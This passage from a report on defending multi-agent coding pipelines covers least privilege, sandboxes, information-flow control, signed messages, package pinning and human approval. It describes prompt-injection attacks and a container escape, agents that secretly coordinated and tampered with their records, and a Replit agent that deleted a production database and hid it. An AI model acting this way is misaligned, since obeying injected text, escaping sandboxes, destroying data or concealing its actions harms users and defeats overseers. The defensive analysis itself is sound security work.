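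Writing the tests from the requirements avoids this problem but creates others. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the description alone, and only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted a correct program written by a human developer. Models also leave gaps in their tests. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 tests by four models and found that they covered only 24% of the negative values (such as a height of −1.75 m), 35% of the missing values and 39% of the empty inputs that they should have tried.

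An outside check can help even if it gives the agent very little information. In Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment, each agent had to complete 20 requests in a row on the same project without learning whether its earlier work was right. On average, the agents finished 51% of the projects correctly. A request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that built on sound code.

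In a second run, the agent received a message whenever its work failed the hidden tests and had one chance to repair the work. The share of correct projects rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but the repairs also broke more of the code that had worked. In a follow-up with two models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that its work had failed.

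Static analysis tools search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They apply fixed rules, so a reassuring comment in the code shouldn't affect their results, and they don't share the programmer agent's training. But they can find only what their rules describe, and a general tool wouldn't have a rule for who is allowed to open a user's weight history. Attackers have also put fabricated tool reports in comments, and an agent may accept them as real, so a pipeline should take results directly from the tool, not from an agent's summary.

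Human reviewers can catch problems in changes that agents approve, as the maintainer in AISI's incident did, but most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not notice that services had been replaced. Asking people to read every change is unlikely to work if agents produce most of them. Running the calculator and reporting that it gives the wrong answer takes less expertise than reviewing code, and Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that even this feedback would help the agents repair their work.

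### Watching the whole team

Some detection methods look at how agents communicate instead of judging each piece of code. GUARDIAN, which Bowers and colleagues cite, represents a team's work as a temporal graph, a series of snapshots with agents as points and messages as lines between them. G-Safeguard also models agents and messages as a graph. Both use the record of who sent what to whom to flag agents or messages that look abnormal, so that the team can isolate them.

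GUARDIAN could expose a Product Manager agent that reads a poisoned web page and suddenly starts sending commands to the Engineer. It is less suited to flaws that agents inherit from a shared model, because if they all overlook the same missing check, none of them looks abnormal. Bowers and colleagues didn't test GUARDIAN against their data-stealing function, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would detect malicious code inside an otherwise routine message.

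False alarms are a serious problem for any such detector, because most agents are honest. As a hypothetical example, if 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest agents would raise nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the pipeline responds. If it isolates MetaGPT's only Engineer, work on the calculator stops. Asking an agent to recheck its work does much less harm. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected correct work from two models, the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the outside check.

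## Limiting what a compromised agent can do

Reviewers and detectors miss some bad work, so a pipeline also needs limits that still hold when an agent is compromised, and these have to be outside the model. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested whether planted instructions could make agents misuse their tools. Each of four models faced 500 attacks in each of two modes. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time when agents chose one step at a time and 79% when they wrote a plan first. More capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's.

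A permission limit removes the harmful option, whereas a warning in a role profile relies on the model to comply. An attacker may be able to trick an agent with an email tool into sending out confidential documents, but Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent without such a tool can't send them, no matter what it reads.

### Least privilege

Under least privilege, each agent has only the rights its job requires. The company lists what each role needs to do and gives each agent its own identity, so the tester can't use the release agent's access. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the list before carrying it out. *Progent* (2025) does this with rules that allow or forbid particular calls.

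Progent's protection depends on how well its rules are written, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. A language model can write and update the rules instead, but a malicious web page might then get the model to loosen them. Progent also checks only tool calls, so it doesn't catch harmful text that an agent writes, including code.

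Rights also have to shrink when one agent passes work to another. Muruaga describes an agent's authority as $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$ is the set of resources it may use, $A$ the types of action it may take, $D$ the classes of data it may see, and $X$ the combinations of actions it may not take. If the orchestrator has authority $S_1$ and the next agent's role allows $S_2$, that agent gets

$R = R_1 \cap R_2, \quad A = A_1 \cap A_2, \quad D = D_1 \cap D_2, \quad X = X_1 \cup X_2$

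When one agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent can do only what both the delegating agent's permissions and its own role allow, and every prohibition from either applies. Suppose the orchestrator may read code, run tests and publish, while the tester's role allows it to read code, run tests and read secrets. The tester can then read code and run tests. It can't publish because its role doesn't allow that, and it can't read secrets because the orchestrator didn't have that permission to pass on.

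The combinations are prohibited because two rights that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads secrets to configure a program and proposes changes to outside projects. An agent that does both in one session could publish the company's passwords. Checking each action separately wouldn't reveal the problem, so the software that checks them has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

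Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. A further check that each action fits the user's declared task helped reduce destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. That check is less reliable because an attacker's action can be the same type as one the task requires. Task completion also fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

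These results come from one independent researcher testing his own system. The figure of zero also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations, which is harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

### Isolated execution

A coding agent has to run code that nobody has checked yet. It should do so in a sandbox, a separate environment that the pipeline creates for one job and deletes afterwards. The sandbox contains a copy of the project but no passwords and none of the developer's other files. A firewall outside the sandbox blocks all connections except those to a few listed addresses.

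A sandbox can fail to contain a compromised agent. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a demonstration in which Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, followed an instruction on a web page to download and run a script. Auto-GPT was running in a container, a common type of sandbox, but the script exploited a misconfiguration to escape and run on the host computer.

Agents can also misuse the listed addresses. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages through a shared package store, so an agent that needs packages should be able to download from such a store but not write to it.

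The build system, which assembles and releases a program, is a less obvious security weakness. It normally has access to sensitive information, as *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) points out. An agent in a sandbox can start a build that runs outside the sandbox with production passwords. If the agent can also write the scripts that the build runs, it indirectly gains the build's access rights, according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026). The scripts should therefore be off limits to agents.

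The build system doesn't have to store permanent passwords either. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) recommends giving each job a signed token that proves its identity to the cloud service. This is meant to replace long-lived publishing tokens like those used by the attackers in the Nx case and by whoever published the unauthorised version of Cline.

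Isolation makes a coding agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think restricting it to trusted documentation and code would limit it significantly, though they did not measure this.

### Keeping commands apart from data

In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the orchestrator changed its plan because of a false error message from a file. One way to prevent this is to keep outside text away from the model that makes the plan.

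The simplest version uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool but never reads its contents.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, takes this further by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a program before anyone opens the untrusted text. Suppose a user wants the BMI calculator to show the standard weight categories from a health website:

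1. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the page, asks the quarantined model for the category limits as numbers, and saves them in the calculator's settings.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each step against the security rules.
3. The page contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's passwords. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no upload step.

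The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong numbers, so that the calculator classifies a healthy person as obese. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in an email example, where an attacker can change the message but not the recipient. The weakness is more serious for a programming team, because the attacker may be able to alter the code itself.

Their safest design for a coding agent therefore restricts what the quarantined model can return. The model converts a library's documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. A malicious instruction is unlikely to survive this conversion, but the coding agent also loses the explanations and examples that would have helped it use the library.

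A more flexible method, information-flow control, attaches a label to every piece of data and keeps track of it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the rule for combining labels. If $z$ comes from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$

For trust, anything derived partly from untrusted text is therefore untrusted. For secrecy, the label can list the people or agents who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, the new label lists only those who may read both. If the coder and the reviewer may read one file, and the reviewer and the release agent may read another, only the reviewer may read a summary of both.

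Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the rule for that tool. It allows an action with serious consequences, such as installing a package, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It allows a message that sends data out under the same condition, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft, lets the planning model open a variable if it needs to. From then on, the model's whole context counts as untrusted, and the software blocks consequential actions or refers them to a person. CaMeL doesn't let the plan depend on what a tool returns. This restriction would make much of programming awkward, because a coder fixing a failing program needs to read the error message before deciding what to do.

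In a team, agents have to preserve the labels and the separation at each handover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data as part of its instructions. Triedman and colleagues' false error message would presumably travel in the data channel and couldn't redirect the orchestrator, but a genuine error message couldn't either.

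Several studies report both how well a defence protects the system and how many tasks the agents complete. *APPA* (2026) uses information-flow control and helps a blocked agent find a permitted way to continue. *SecureClaw* (2026) has software outside the agent authorise each action before it takes effect.

| Defence | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights that shrink with each handover (Muruaga) | AgentDojo | Data theft: 75–100% → 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 points fewer |
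| *APPA* | AgentThreatBench | 30–39.5% → 0% | 90–92.5% → 64–77% |
| *SecureClaw* | ASB | 0% with the defence | 88.9% with the defence |
| CaMeL and FIDES (Kolluri and colleagues) | AgentDojo | None by design, if labels and rules are correct | Up to 30% fewer |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the benchmarks and attacks differ. None of the figures comes from a software team, and a coding agent reads untrusted text far more often than an agent that books hotels.

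How a system handles a blocked action greatly affects how useful it is. *APPA* reports that its agent completed only 35.0% of tasks on a second benchmark without plans for getting around a block, and 56.5% without the ability to hand part of the work to a separate branch. No attack succeeded in either case, so these recovery features made the agent more useful but were not the source of its security.

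The main argument for accepting the drawbacks of these limits is that defences relying on a model to recognise an attack remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

Rearranging the team can reduce the loss from information-flow control, but only up to a point. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied who talks to whom, the number of agents and the distribution of tools. The best designs balanced direct communication against keeping agents' contexts separate, but they still had some loss. The remaining step is deciding when it's safe to relax a label, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open problem.

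### Signed messages and a record of origin

An attacker can also pretend to be one of the agents. Sotiropoulos describes an attack in which someone registers a fake agent with a copied description, and the real agents accept it and send it their messages. The attacker can then read or change the real agents' instructions.

Digital signatures prevent agents from acting on altered messages. The software that runs each agent uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact text of every message. The recipient's software checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the message if the text has changed. The private key must stay outside the model's context, or a prompt injection could make the agent reveal it. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends such checks between a model, the system that retrieves documents for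 it, and its tools.

A valid signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. The false error message in Triedman and colleagues' attack would have carried the file agent's valid signature. The recipient also needs the message's provenance, a record of where its contents came from, to know that the file agent was repeating text from an outside file.

For code, the record can start with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The pipeline records which agents wrote, reviewed and tested the version with that hash. If somebody alters the program after the review, its hash changes and no longer matches the approved one.

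Agents must not be able to edit this record, since some of the OpenAI agents in METR's investigation tried to tamper with theirs. In Muruaga's system, software outside the agents writes the record and blocks any action it can't record.

### Pinned packages

A project that always installs the newest version of its packages will install a malicious version when that is the newest. In March 2026, LiteLLM, a package that connects CrewAI and dozens of other agent frameworks to models, contained attackers' code for three hours. It was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in those hours, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

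Pinning a package means recording the exact version the project uses and the fingerprint of its contents. The installer recomputes the fingerprint at each installation and stops if it differs. A project that had pinned an older LiteLLM would have been safe unless somebody changed the pin during those three hours. Recording only the version number gives less protection, because an attacker may be able to replace the contents without changing the number.

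Pinning doesn't protect against a package that was malicious from the start. If a coder agent invents a package name that an attacker has already registered, the pipeline will pin the malware and install it every time, so somebody has to check each package before its first use. Pins also delay security fixes, so the project needs to review updates regularly.

### Asking a person first

Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database or publishing a program that thousands of people install. Sotiropoulos cites an agent on the coding platform Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive said the agent then hid what it had done.

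An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" isn't enough, because the agent can ignore it. In an enforced approval step, the agent can only propose the action. Ordinary software holds the proposal and shows a person exactly what will happen. Each approval covers only that one action. An automated reply, like the one GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated as permission in AISI's simulation, must not count as approval.

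People who have to approve every action will stop reading the requests, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers let unsafe actions through. They also warn that a hijacked coding agent can avoid asking for approval by writing a program that needs a malicious package and leaving the user to install it.

Kolluri and colleagues count how many human approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. They argue that information-flow control helps by lowering this number, since a person has to review only the actions that the rules don't allow automatically. On AgentDojo, a basic version of information-flow control cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the share of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when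 nobody was available to approve anything.

Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, one approval replaces ten. This saves time, but a person who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email also approves the actions it leads to.

### Which agent could ship malware alone?

Suppose four agents build and release the BMI calculator. They share one store of secrets, which contains the token for publishing new versions. The release agent publishes whatever is in the repository once the reviewer has approved it and the tests have passed. The agents have these rights:

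| Agent | Read secrets | Write code | Run code | Reach the network | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tester | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any one of these agents could ship malicious code. The release agent can change the program and publish it. The coder and the tester have no right to publish, as the "No" in the last column shows, but each can read the token and use it over the network to publish anyway. The reviewer has the fewest rights, yet it can add a data-stealing function and approve its own change. The tests would probably still pass, because the function doesn't affect the BMI.

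The company can fix this by moving the token to a publishing service, which is ordinary software without a language model, and reducing the agents' rights:

| Agent | Read secrets | Write code | Run code | Reach the network | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | No | Program files only | In a sandbox | Download approved packages only | No |
| Reviewer | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tester | No | Test files only | In a sandbox | No | No |
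| Release agent | No | No | No | Publishing service only | Can request it |

The service builds the program with a script that no agent can edit and leaves out the test files. It publishes a version only if the reviewer and the tester have both signed its fingerprint and a person has approved the release.

A compromised reviewer can now approve bad code but can't write any, and a compromised tester can only report false results. A compromised release agent could request an old approved version with a known flaw, so the service should accept only the latest approved version. The orchestrator needs none of these rights.

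The coder can still write malware, but it can't ship it unless the reviewer and the person who approves the release both miss it. That is a real possibility, given how much faulty code the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment accepted. The company can also reduce the damage by restricting the finished program. A BMI calculator doesn't need the internet, and if the user's device blocks its access, a hidden function can't send anything out.

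The arrangement also assumes that only one agent is compromised. If all four run on a model with the same backdoor, the person and the fixed rules are the only independent checks left.

These limits are quite inconvenient for the team. The coder can't look up an answer online or try a new package without approval. The reviewer has to send back even a misspelt label instead of correcting it, which takes extra model calls. The tester can't check whether the calculator works with a live service. If the calculator gives wrong results on a Saturday night, the repair has to wait until someone is awake to approve it.

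### Official guidance and what is binding

The most detailed guidance comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free advice on software security. In December 2025 it released a list of the ten main risks of agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, poisoned components and memory, forged messages between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates the list with real incidents and uses the attack on Amazon Q as its example of tool misuse.

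The recommended measures are mostly the ones described above. In his slides, Sotiropoulos advises companies to limit each agent's tools, run agents in sandboxes, tie credentials to one workflow, sign messages, pin versions and require approval for individual actions. He also recommends limiting how fast agents can act and holding regular exercises in which testers attack the system. NIST, the US standards agency, hosts the slides on its website, but the advice is OWASP's.

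OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the community's catalogue of threats to teams of agents. It combines the catalogue with MAESTRO, a method that looks for threats in each layer of a system, and works through case studies. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps in the guide's coverage, including agents that pass on more authority than they should and agents that secretly coordinate. The OpenAI agents secretly coordinated a year later. OWASP has continued to add material and announced an Agent Control Standard in September 2026.

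The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has published a concept paper on adapting SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, for AI systems. The paper's examples include single agents and teams of agents. NIST also asked for comments on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend current frameworks instead of creating a new one.

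None of these documents about agents is law. US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, but a concept paper creates no new duties for them. A company has to follow OWASP's lists only if a regulator or contract requires it, or if it has promised a customer that it will. The British government's code of practice on AI security is also voluntary, although Sotiropoulos says his guide to implementing it is now part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

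### Why permissions don't stop biased code

These controls would not have stopped the function that rejected transgender journalism graduates. The coder needed only permission to write code. It didn't have to read a secret, install a package or contact anyone. In the restricted pipeline above, the reviewer and tester could sign the function in good faith, and every signature would pass the publishing service's check.

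Muruaga explicitly excludes this kind of problem. The system limits which actions agents can take and combine, but doesn't check whether a permitted action is the right one. Information-flow control has the same gap. Kolluri and colleagues treat the planning model as trusted, so a stereotype from its training would not be labeled with a warning.

Permissions help more with some technical biases. If a coder agent tries to replace Dragonfly with Google's paid speech service, a list of approved packages and addresses can block the change until someone approves it. A company can write that list because it knows which suppliers it wants, but it can't write a similar list of forbidden conditions in code, because whether a rule about sex is discriminatory depends on the program.

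The nearest equivalent is to withhold an attribute from the coder when the task clearly doesn't need it, or to have the publishing service reject any version that hasn't passed a bias test such as Solar. The permission then only enforces the test, and a rule based on a proxy for the attribute would still get through.
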